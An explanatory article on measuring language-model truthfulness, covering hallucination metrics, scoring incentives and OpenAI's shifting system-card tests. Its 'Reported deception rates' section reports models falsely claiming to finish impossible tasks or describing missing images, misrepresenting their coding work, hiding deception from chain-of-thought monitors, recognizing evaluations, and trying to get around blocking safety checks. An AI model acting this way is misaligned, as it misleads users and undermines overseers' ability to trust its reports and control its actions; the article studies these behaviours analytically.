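# Can anyone verify that language models are becoming more truthful?

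## What it would mean for language models to become more truthful

Large language models are programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people use these chatbots to look things up. Some of the answers are false. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination, and the companies that build the models regularly announce that the newest one hallucinates less than the last. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that in the company's own tests, the version called gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than its predecessor o3.

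Confirming such a trend from outside these companies, over several years and across vendors, is harder than putting the same questions to the old model and the new one and counting the mistakes. The old model may no longer be available, and the new product may search the web where the old one answered from memory. Questions that have been on the internet for years may be in the training data, and new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Even perfect access would leave another difficulty, because "fewer mistakes" has several meanings, and a model can improve on one of them while getting worse on another.

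### Truthfulness, honesty and knowledge

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet when they make statements, separate three properties that ordinary speech runs together. For every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

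A system is truthful if it is both honest and undeluded. Honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system that holds a false belief will sincerely repeat it. Real systems are honest and undeluded to varying degrees, and Evans and colleagues count a system as more truthful when more of its statements represent the truth more accurately.

Truthfulness is easier to track over time than honesty because checking it requires only comparing a statement with the facts. Checking honesty also requires knowing what the system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs a language model has, if any. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, handles this by treating consistent responses as a sign of belief. It compares what a model states with what it believes in this sense, and separately compares the belief with the facts. Most tests of factual correctness don't measure belief. *Representation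 Engineering* (2023) points out that a false answer may come from a lack of capability or from dishonesty, and a test that looks only at the answer cannot distinguish the two. A falling factual error rate (the share of answers, or of single claims within answers, that are false) is therefore evidence about truthfulness, but it doesn't show whether models are becoming more honest.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent can always be honest, even with limited information, but may be unable to be truthful if it does not know everything about its environment.

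Evans and colleagues note that a system that states nothing is trivially truthful and honest, and that if it also has no beliefs, it is trivially undeluded. *TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, deliberately counts "I don't know" as truthful, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The test therefore has a second score, for informativeness. Any sensible measurement needs a similar record of how much the model can answer correctly, which is called "knowledge" below. Declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", is usually called abstention.

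### Right, wrong and abstained

A model can answer a short factual question with a single correct answer correctly or incorrectly, or it can abstain. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this three-way split in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions that has become a standard test. In one example, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is an abstention.

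Whether a reply counts as wrong or as not attempted can depend on the grading rules. One example is a reply that it was either Weghorst or van Dijk. Under the original SimpleQA instructions to the grader (the person or, more often, the language model that marks the answers), this reply is wrong because it contradicts the correct answer, even though it hedges. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the test, treats a reply that offers several candidates without settling on one as not attempted.

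A long answer, such as a biography, may contain dozens of claims, most of them true, so one must also choose whether to measure the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. If each claim has a probability e of being false, independently of the rest, then a response with n claims contains at least one falsehood with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e at 2%, that is 18% for responses of ten claims and 45% for responses of thirty. Errors in real answers probably cluster, so the actual numbers will differ, but a company can still lower the response-level rate simply by making its chatbot's answers shorter, even if the claim-level rate stays the same. It can also lower the claim-level rate without removing any falsehoods, by padding answers with claims that are easy to get right.

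OpenAI reported both measures for GPT-5. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, the fast version of the model had a claim-level error rate 26% lower than GPT-4o's, counting minor and major errors, and gave 44% fewer responses with a major error. The two figures therefore differ in the severity of the errors they include as well as in whether they count claims or responses.

### Five ways to score the same answers

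Suppose a model answers c questions correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on a. Four rates and one net score are commonly used to summarize these counts. The table gives them for two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. Both took the test closed-book, answering from memory without search or documents. OpenAI's web post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

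| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + a) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | i / (c + i + a) | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | i / (c + i) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly | i / (i + a) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + a) | −51 | −4 |

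Whether the newer model improved depends on the measure. Its accuracy fell slightly, but its wrong answers also fell, by two thirds as a share of all questions and by much less as a share of the questions it attempted. More than half of its answers to these deliberately difficult questions are still wrong.

Which of these rates best measures truthfulness depends on what one wants to know. *Truthful AI* defines truthfulness in terms of statements, and a model that abstains makes no statement, so the share of attempts that are wrong fits that definition most closely. Someone who wants to know how many false answers to expect from a thousand questions needs the share of all questions answered wrongly. This second rate can fall without the model's answers becoming more reliable. If a model began skipping half of the questions at random, its wrong answers would fall by about half as a share of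 all questions but stay about the same as a share of attempts.

The fourth measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a knowledge test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, uses this measure under the name "hallucination rate", with partially correct answers added to the denominator. The measure is reasonable, but it can rise over time even if models give no more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 20 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 50. Its rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If a later model gets 60 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, its rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The rate has doubled, although the later model gives the same number of wrong answers and three times as many correct ones.

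OpenAI also publishes a "hallucination rate" for SimpleQA, meaning the share of all questions answered wrongly. Elsewhere in the same GPT-5 document, the phrase means the share of factual claims that contain an error. At least three denominators are therefore in use, and a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one applies. For o4-mini, switching between two of them changes the rate from 75% to 99%.

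The net score combines right and wrong answers into one number. A model that abstains from every question scores 0, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

None of these measures settles how much of the change between the two OpenAI models is a change in what they know. An experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, comes close to settling it. They put the SimpleQA questions to both models again, first without further instruction. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and gave no answer to the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Then they told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and invited them to make their best guess. This time GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong,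 and o4-mini got 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong.

When both models guess, their results are almost the same. The newer model can recall about as many of these facts as the older one, but it differs in when it declines to answer. Unlike the coin-flipper, it doesn't decline at random. Compared with its own guessing run, its right answers fell by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. This is a real gain in truthfulness with almost no gain in knowledge, but it would appear as a small decline in a series of accuracy scores.

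### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

While building a model, developers choose between candidate versions partly by their test scores, so the scoring rule can shape the behavior it measures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from OpenAI staff, bases an explanation of persistent hallucination on this effect.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. If a model names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of such questions it will score higher than a model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found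 that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though perhaps less than it would give to a fair answer containing invented facts.

Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The expected score from guessing becomes p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

This is the break-even confidence. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75%; the 2026 version has 3.) Accuracy uses L = 0. The net score in the table uses L = 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong.

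Some compromise measures reward guessing more than they appear to. Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are right. The formula is 2c / (2c + 2i + a), where c, i and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. They warn that it encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the threshold is actually lower. One more guess raises the score if its chance of being right exceeds half of the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 30% gains from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

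The claim that models keep hallucinating because developers pursue accuracy is empirical, so the arithmetic, though beyond dispute, can't establish it alone. Kalai and colleagues provide some evidence in the 2026 paper. They added a simple safeguard to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5): the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced both wrong answers and accuracy for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. When each wrong answer loses a point, however, the safeguard raises GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28. A team therefore has a reason to drop the safeguard if it reports accuracy, and to keep it if it reports the score with the penalty.

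This shows that the incentive exists, but not that developers give in to it. The model in the table is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than its predecessor. Developers may already feel less pressure to maximize accuracy than they did. If so, scores will be harder to compare over time. As developers come to care more about wrong answers, models will abstain more, and error rates over all questions will fall whether or not the models have learned anything.

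### What a trend claim has to hold constant

Anyone who claims that models became more truthful between two dates is comparing two scores. The difference reflects a change in the models only if the questions, grader, configuration and scoring rule stay the same, or if the claimant corrects for any changes in them. A change to the questions, grader or configuration causes a series break if it makes the scores before and after it not directly comparable.

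The scoring rule is the easiest to repair, because anyone who has the counts of right, wrong and abstained answers can compute every measure in the table, even years later. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a model with 24% accuracy could have answered the other 76% of questions wrongly or abstained on all of them. But recalculating the scores cannot undo a rule's effect on a model whose developers were trying to score well under it.

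An error rate depends on the questions as well as the model. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so o4-mini's 75% error rate on it doesn't estimate how often the model misled its users. Even if the questions stay equally difficult, a change in the question mix, the proportions of different kinds of question, can change the average error rate. The grader matters too, as the rule about hedged answers showed. If the grader applies the newer instructions only to the newer models, the rate of wrong answers may drop without any model having changed.

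Configuration covers everything around the model that affects its answers, including whether it can search, how long it reasons, what standing instructions it has, and which other model takes over when it is busy. Search makes a large difference. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 tests, the lowest claim-level error rate among seven models asked for biographies is 3.7%. In the companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers five of the seven, the lowest is 1.0%. A sentence in the prompt can matter even more. The invitation to guess raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7% on the same questions.

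Keeping the configuration fixed is difficult because a model's name does not fully specify it. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) reports that o4-mini answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 79% incorrectly. Four months later, the GPT-5 document gave its results as 24% and 75%. The larger o3's accuracy rose from 49% to 54% between the two documents. That five-point change is five times the lead of the new gpt-5-thinking, which scored 55%. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may vary slightly from those published at launch. Rerunning the original versions would help show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the testing, but OpenAI now labels o3 and o4-mini as no longer in production.

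## What AI companies report about their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish documents called system cards or model cards with most major releases. After a company withdraws a model, these may be the only record of how often it was wrong. The company chooses the questions, the grader and the older model used for comparison, and it can change these choices for the next release. Readers have to combine these documents to see a trend over several years, and OpenAI's show how hard that is.

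### OpenAI's measures from GPT-4 to GPT-6.1

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a result on questions it had designed to provoke errors. By early 2025 it was using two sets of short factual questions, the public SimpleQA and PersonQA, an internal set about people. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it began testing models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports only results on such prompts.

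In 2026 OpenAI turned to testing its models on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. These conversations are the only hallucination test in *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Between the two, an August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), combined the conversations with two other sets of difficult prompts. The test appears again in two October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant come from Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization*, which relays OpenAI's claims.

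| Model and date | Test | Grader | Search | Compared with | Result | Change in the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's own adversarial questions | Comparison with ideal human answers | Off | GPT-3.5 | Accuracy 19 points higher | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | PersonQA | Comparison with known answers | Off | o1 | 33% and 48% of questions answered wrongly (o1: 16%) | New questions; wrong answers now counted separately |
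| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | SimpleQA | Comparison with known answers | Off | o1 | 51% and 79% of questions answered wrongly (o1: 44%) | Public questions |
| GPT-5 (fast version), August 2025 | Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | Language model with web access | On | GPT-4o | 9.6% of claims wrong (GPT-4o: 12.9%) | New prompts, grader and denominator; search on |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | Language model with web access | On | o3 | 4.5% of claims wrong (o3: 12.7%) | As in the row above |
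| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long answers | o3 with web access | On and off | o3 | Less than a fifth as many wrong claims | New tests |
| gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | SimpleQA | Comparison with known answers | Off | o3 | 40% of questions answered wrongly (o3: 46%) | PersonQA gone |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | Language model with web access | On and off | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | On par or slightly better | SimpleQA, LongFact and FActScore gone |
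| GPT-5.5 Instant, by May 2026 | Internal prompts; user-flagged conversations | Not stated | Not stated | Previous default model | 52.5% fewer false claims; 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations | Flagged conversations added |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | User-flagged conversations | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors | Flagged conversations only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (new version), August 2026 | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | Language model with web access | Not stated | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower on all three | Two prompt sets added; different comparison model |
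| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged conversations | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors | Two prompt sets gone |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | User-flagged conversations | Not stated | Not stated | Older model | Reportedly from 53.6% to 16.7% | – |

PersonQA is the clearest case in which the newer models did worse. OpenAI said in April 2025 that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong. o3 did get more questions right, at 59%, compared with 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini. But if PersonQA's hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as SimpleQA's is, the share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from 25% for o1 to 36% for o3 and 57% for o4-mini. That would mean o3 answered more questions than o1 and was less reliable when it answered. Four months later, PersonQA was missing from the hallucination section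 of the GPT-5 document. OpenAI kept SimpleQA, on which o3 had also done worse than o1, so it would be unfair to assume that it left out PersonQA to hide bad news. But outsiders can't tell from that document whether GPT-5 reversed the decline on PersonQA.

The August and December 2025 rows appear to use the same test, but their results for the same model differ. The chart in the GPT-5 document shows gpt-5-thinking making an error in 4.5% of its claims and a major error in 4.8% of its responses. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 document puts these rates at about 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. Within four months, the claim-level rate fell by three quarters while the response-level rate rose by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or how the grader divides answers into claims, and the model behind the name may also have changed.

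When both models were measured in December, the figure was 1.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is 27% lower. Using the August figure for gpt-5-thinking (4.5%) instead makes the fall more than 80%, but most of that apparent improvement comes from a change in measurement between August and December.

The December figures also show that the error rate did not fall with every release. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, with errors in 1.5% of claims and major errors in 8.8% of responses. Aigazine describes the GPT-5.2 result as a drop of 30 to 40 percent, while OpenAI calls the model "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Both descriptions are defensible because GPT-5.2 improved much more on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-5.

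The choice of comparison model matters even more in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations. In August, it found that a different version, also called GPT-5.6 Sol, had an error rate about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on flagged conversations. OpenAI released the August version for ChatGPT to replace GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, and kept the July version in its coding product. Both results may well be right, because the size of the improvement depends on which versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are compared.

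Percentage improvements are also hard to use without the underlying rates. The blogger karozieminski relays a claim from OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 that the model's individual claims are right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 must then have been right on at most about 81% of the claims, since 81% times 1.23 is about 100%. The prompts must therefore have been far harder than the ones on which GPT-5 Thinking erred in 1% of claims.

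OpenAI also changed the purpose of its tests, which matters more than any single swap of prompts. In 2025 its main test was meant to estimate how often ChatGPT gives false information in ordinary use. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in fewer than 1% of claims in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. The 2026 prompt sets no longer serve that purpose. OpenAI states that its August results "do not reflect production prevalence", and that even the set representative of factuality-heavy conversations is meant as a sensitive signal for research. The hallucination sections for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra therefore don't continue the one series that directly estimated errors in everyday use.

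### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have used other measures. For its Claude 3 model card of March 2024, Anthropic tested its models on internal question sets and counted right answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty separately. On 100Q Hard, a set of obscure questions, Claude 3 Opus got 46.5% right, almost twice as many as Claude 2.1, and gave fewer wrong answers. For Google's first Gemini report, in December 2023, human annotators found factual errors in 6.7% of a Gemini Pro model's responses before training aimed at factuality and 3.8% after it. That comparison measures the effect of one stage of training, not progress from one product to the next.

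Google later adopted public tests. In 2025 it reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA, and when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it switched to SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the question set. It tested both models on the revised questions, so their scores of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro are comparable. However, these accuracy scores don't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer.

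No measure in the safety documents covers all three companies over two years. SimpleQA came closest, but it dates only from late 2024, and OpenAI's hallucination sections for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no SimpleQA result. OpenAI replaced it with a test made up of private ChatGPT conversations, so Anthropic and Google can't run the test on their own models.

### Tests built from earlier models' failures

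A test made from conversations in which earlier models failed is appealing because it concentrates on questions that people really asked and that a model really got wrong. But it also favors models that did not supply the failures, by a surprising amount.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each gives a wrong answer to 9.8% of the same 1,000 prompts. Each model errs 80% of the time on the 100 prompts that are hard for it and 2% of the time on the other 900, which makes 80 + 18 = 98 errors. A prompt that is hard for the old model is no more likely than any other to be hard for the new one.

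Now collect the 98 prompts that the old model got wrong and use them as a test. About 80 come from its hard set, and 18 are easy prompts on which it happened to slip. If the old model answers all of them again, it can be expected to make

80 × 0.80 + 18 × 0.02 ≈ 64 errors,

an error rate of about 66%. For the new model these are just 98 ordinary prompts, and it errs on about 10% of them. The test shows a fall from 66% to 10%, although neither model is better than the other. If one collected the new model's failures instead, the old model would appear to be the better one by the same margin.

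Real successors probably share many of their predecessors' weaknesses, which reduces the effect. If half of the old model's hard prompts are also hard for the new model, the new model's error rate on the test is about 35%. If the hard sets are identical, both models have an error rate of 66% and the distortion disappears.

The effect also disappears if the failures came from neither of the models being compared. If they came from a third model whose hard prompts are unrelated to those of either, both models in the example would err on about 10%. But if one of the two resembles the third model more closely, it will find more of the same prompts hard. OpenAI's descriptions don't make clear how far this condition holds, because they say only that the flagged conversations came from users of "prior models", which could include the comparison model or only older ones.

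The reported fall from 53.6% to 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra is smaller than the fall in the example, which involved no improvement. OpenAI advertises "a significant step up on factuality" in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. That may be true, but a fall of this size on this kind of test can't establish it unless we also know where the failures came from.

Some evidence suggests that selection had a modest effect on OpenAI's results. If it explained most of the August improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol should have reduced errors more on the flagged conversations than on the other prompts, but OpenAI found a reduction of roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by roughly 30% on both flagged and factuality-heavy conversations, and by over 60% on high-stakes prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant also improved less on flagged conversations than elsewhere, according to the claims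 Engadget relays. The comparison is imperfect because the sets differ in difficulty and OpenAI selected all three August sets to show situations where the model is most likely to hallucinate. If past errors guided that selection, the same distortion may affect all three.

For the flagged conversations, OpenAI reports whether the new response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer errors overall. In some of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol must therefore have replaced the flagged error with a new one.

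Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a test built from flagged conversations probably misses the most convincing falsehoods. Companies may also train on such conversations. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card that it had trained the model on ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual. If the test includes conversations used in training, or close variants of them, newer models will do better on it than on errors that nobody flagged.

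A different problem arises if OpenAI adds the latest model's failures to the test set at each release. Each new model would then be compared with a predecessor whose mistakes had just been added. In the example above, this would produce a fall from 66% to 10% at every release, even if all the models were equally good. It would also be wrong to combine the published reductions. A 37.3% reduction followed by a 60% reduction would mean 75% fewer errors only if both comparisons used the same conversations and grader.

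OpenAI warns that these conversations are "not a representative slice of all production traffic" and that error rates on them should be much higher than in production. These warnings apply to the level of the error rate but not to the bias in the comparison between two models, which would remain even if every reader understood that the prompts were unusually hard.

Shorter answers may also account for part of the improvement. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-6 Sol's responses were on average about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the earlier example of thirty-claim responses with errors in 2% of claims, shortening the responses by that much would lower the share containing an error from 45% to about 28%. Length can't explain the whole improvement across the GPT-6 family, because GPT-6 Astra also made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its HealthBench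 answers were almost as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. A claim-level error rate for GPT-6 Sol, like the one OpenAI reported in August, would help separate the two explanations.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has also developed a method, which it calls deployment simulation, that avoids choosing conversations by their failures. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI drew a uniform sample of past ChatGPT text conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It removed the last response in each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. A language model then labeled the replacements for unwanted behavior.

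OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 and compared the two simulations. Comparing a simulation of the new model with real results from the old one would mix up differences between the models with differences between simulation and reality. Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations also tests the method, because OpenAI knows how often GPT-5.5 misbehaved in the original conversations. For disallowed content, such as harassment, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. For deceptive and otherwise misaligned behavior, the factor was 1.5, and OpenAI found some differences too large to attribute to chance.

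In principle, the method suits the question of truthfulness well because it holds the mix of questions constant, uses what people actually ask, and samples uniformly, so neither model's failures get extra weight. So far, OpenAI has applied it to disallowed content and misaligned behavior, but not to the factual error rates in the table. The nearest category is fabricated facts. OpenAI reports an increase there for GPT-5.6 but plays it down because the overall rate is very low and the grader for this category is less precise than others. The increase is not among the changes OpenAI considers statistically significant. Still, the simulation does not support the slight improvement that the same document reports on flagged conversations.

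Simulations of this kind have several limits. The new model writes only the final response, so the earlier conversation still reflects the old model's behavior, including any mistakes. The simulation doesn't show how the user would have replied, and people may ask a better model different questions. Smaller changes are also hard to trust. The simulation predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the method's estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing the two models assumes that the simulation distorts their behavior in the same way. OpenAI also used a lenient threshold, at which about one test in ten gives a positive result by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories.

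The most convincing check would be to publish a forecast before a release and compare it with what happens afterwards. OpenAI could have done this for GPT-5.5, since it had published estimates in that model's system card. But by the time it wrote the GPT-5.6 document, it had changed the simulation so much that the earlier estimates couldn't be compared with later production rates, "making it infeasible to fairly validate them". The company says it will prioritize such checks in future documents. The failed check concerned disallowed content and misaligned behavior, so it doesn't cast doubt on any particular hallucination figure. It does show that improving a method can make results from different periods incomparable, even for company staff who have all the data.

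### Reported deception rates

OpenAI reports separately on deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. This comes closer to measuring honesty than any factual error rate does. In the GPT-5 tests, OpenAI gave models coding tasks they could not complete, broken browsing tools and questions about missing images. A model counted as deceptive if, for example, it claimed to have finished the task or described the missing image.

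| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Missing images, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is very large on the first three tests and modest on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking in the same kinds of environments as the first three tests, with unsolvable coding tasks, disabled tools or missing images, and had rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The model learned to behave better in these situations, but AbstentionBench gives a better idea of how much it improved in others.

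OpenAI tested whether models would invent answers about missing images, and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing to do so than earlier models. This was partly because some prompts gave strict instructions, such as to output only a whole number, and the model obeyed them instead of pointing out that there was no image. The test therefore measured deception as well as how the model handled a conflict between following instructions and abstaining.

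OpenAI has also tried to measure deception in real use. In a large sample of real conversations from before its release, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-5.1 and slightly less often than GPT-5. Deception here includes invented facts and citations, and answers that are more confident than the model's own reasoning, so it overlaps with hallucination. The figure comes from monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A decline in this rate across models could therefore mean that they deceive less or that their chains of thought reveal less of their deception. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

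Tests that examine what the model tells the user avoid this problem. On two such tests, with both models at their highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often. But models may recognize that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of them, GPT-6 Sol's in 4.76% and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.56%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. Excluding tasks where any of the three models showed such awareness hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in serious misbehavior. That is reassuring, but it covers only awareness that the models put into words. The tests also keep changing. For example, the list of deception tests for Astra includes "Coding Deception",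 which OpenAI's October update, a month later, replaces with "Blocker Deception".

### The case for testing in private

The companies have good reason to rely on their own data, because only they can see what people ask their chatbots. A public set of obscure trivia questions is a poor measure of how often people get wrong advice about their tax returns, which depends on how many people ask about tax, how they phrase their questions and whether the chatbot searches the web. The production tests for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 took these factors into account, and no outsider could have done so on the same scale.

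Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and OpenAI has retired several safety tests for this reason. Tests on ordinary prompts have a related problem, because models are harder to compare when errors are rare. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.8% by the usual statistical standards takes about 35,000 claims from each model, even if every claim counts as independent. Distinguishing 50% from 40%, which is also a reduction by a fifth, takes fewer than 400 answers. A developer who has to choose soon between two versions of a model will understandably prefer hard prompts. But saturation doesn't explain why SimpleQA disappeared from the hallucination sections. When OpenAI reported it for GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking still answered 40% of the questions wrongly.

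Privacy is the best argument against releasing the conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and they may still be recognizable after their names are removed. Publishing the conversations would also make them useless as a test, since anyone could then train a model on them.

A company could still disclose which models supplied the flagged conversations, when it last changed the set, and how the old model does on the new model's failures. It could also run the same models on the old and new versions of a test. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it revised five of its alignment tests, including two on deception, and published new scores for GPT-6 Astra alongside the original ones. One of the five tests measures how often a model tries to get around a safety check that has blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases on the original version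 and 7.3% on the revised one.

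## Public question sets reused for years

Anyone can test new models on a published question set, unlike OpenAI's flagged conversations. Two sets have been used this way to track factual correctness, TruthfulQA from 2021 and SimpleQA from 2024. In both cases, the meaning of the score changed even though the questions stayed the same, so a rising score does not necessarily mean that models are improving.

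### TruthfulQA and the popular mistake

Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA* to catch imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that a language model learns from its training text. A model learns by predicting human writing, and people often write things that are false. If a false answer is common enough in the training text, a model that has learned the text well will tend to repeat it. For example, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

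TruthfulQA began with questions that some people would get wrong. Its developers put each one to GPT-3 several times and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned about the model's errors to write another 380 questions, which they didn't test on it.

The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. 58% of its answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. The human score was 94% true and 87% both true and informative, but it comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

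Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The questions had been filtered to remove ones that the largest GPT-3 got right, which could have produced this pattern. But the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which weren't used for the filtering, showed the same trend. When Lin, Hilton and Evans changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. The larger models of 2021 therefore seem to have been more likely to repeat misconceptions.

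### How the scores rose

That trend did not last. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models often had the highest scores. Even base models, which have only learned to predict text, now seem to improve with size. Chat models, which developers train further to give good answers, score substantially higher than base models of similar general ability. This gap is probably TruthfulQA's best sign of real progress, because the comparison holds ability roughly constant.

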